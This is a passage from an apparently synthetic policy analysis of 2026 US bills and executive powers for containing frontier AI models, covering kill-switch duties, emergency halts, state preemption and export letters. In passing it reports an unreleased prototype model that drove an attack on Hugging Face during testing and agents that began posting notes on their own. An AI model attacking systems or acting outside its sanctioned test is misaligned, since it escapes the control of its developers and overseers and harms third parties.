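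In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, proposed adding language on containing models to address such incidents directly, and he pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill to widen incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for developers whose models help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

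The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, shows how easily a statute can fail to cover the event that prompted it, in this case the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The model that drove the attack was an unreleased prototype in a structured test.

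Other proposals would let the government act before a release. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block the deployment of models that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and models that improve themselves. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, urged Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

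Such a power would fit the case of the American developer about to publish its weights, because an assessor could test the model while the weights were still private. The government would still face the First Amendment objection, though a statute with clear standards would have a better chance in court than an export letter. A power limited to deployment would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype, which was never deployed. American legislation also cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing a model.

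### Objections to the bills

The most organised opposition concerns state law. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state rules in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A weak federal law that displaced California's Senate Bill 53 could leave the public with less protection.

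Trahan's rewrite would instead set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. That makes it much less appealing to industry, which wants a single national rulebook. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

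A more serious objection is that an emergency power could be misused. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the commerce secretary, the official who sent Anthropic the June letter without publishing his evidence. Rozenshtein described that letter as "standardless" and partly the result of personality conflicts. A statutory test of imminent catastrophe is stricter than anything in the letter, but a secretary who wanted to hurt a company could exaggerate the danger. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring an outside assessment, a short expiry date and prompt review by a judge.

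The government may also lack staff who can judge models well. The Brennan Center argues that staff cuts have eliminated decades of cybersecurity expertise at agencies that the June executive order relies on. An agency that cannot run its own tests would depend on the developer's evidence or a competitor's complaint, which is a reason to fund testers when granting any new power.

Politics may keep the bills from becoming law for now. They lapse in January 2027 if this Congress does not pass them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has said he does not want to restrict AI companies. In February his administration called a Utah bill with similar duties and the same 10²⁶ threshold "unfixable", and the bill failed in the state senate.

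### The case for using existing powers better

A defender of the existing powers could say that the main failure of 2026 was how officials used them. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained in June that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Published criteria would answer that complaint without a new law. BIS could quickly list the capabilities that justify a letter and the tests it will use. The Pentagon could finish its security rules under section 1513, and the president could order a section 705 inquiry after every serious incident.

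This approach would cover more than the table shows, because most frontier developers have foreign customers and staff, and nearly all want government business. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials can also revise criteria faster than Congress can amend a statute, which matters when models change every few months. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, made a related case in August for a network of industry contacts that can adapt when a breach occurs, rather than "the government pen just proceeding in a vacuum".

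Published criteria would make the powers fairer and more predictable, and officials should adopt them whatever Congress does. They could significantly improve the security of contractors' weights and the control of exports of unpublished models. But they would not give BIS authority over a domestic test. When OpenAI's agents began posting notes in May, there was no export to license and the prototype was not for sale, so officials would have had no power to order OpenAI to stop, even if their published criteria had described the danger perfectly.

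The existing powers also work on domestic risks mainly as threats. A company that wants a Pentagon contract or fears another export letter may pause a dangerous test when an official asks. That may be enough if the official is competent and the company cooperates. If the company refuses, officials must either give up or punish it through a power meant for something else, as they did when Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable. A statute covering the test itself would let officials order the pause directly and let the company ask a judge whether the danger was real.
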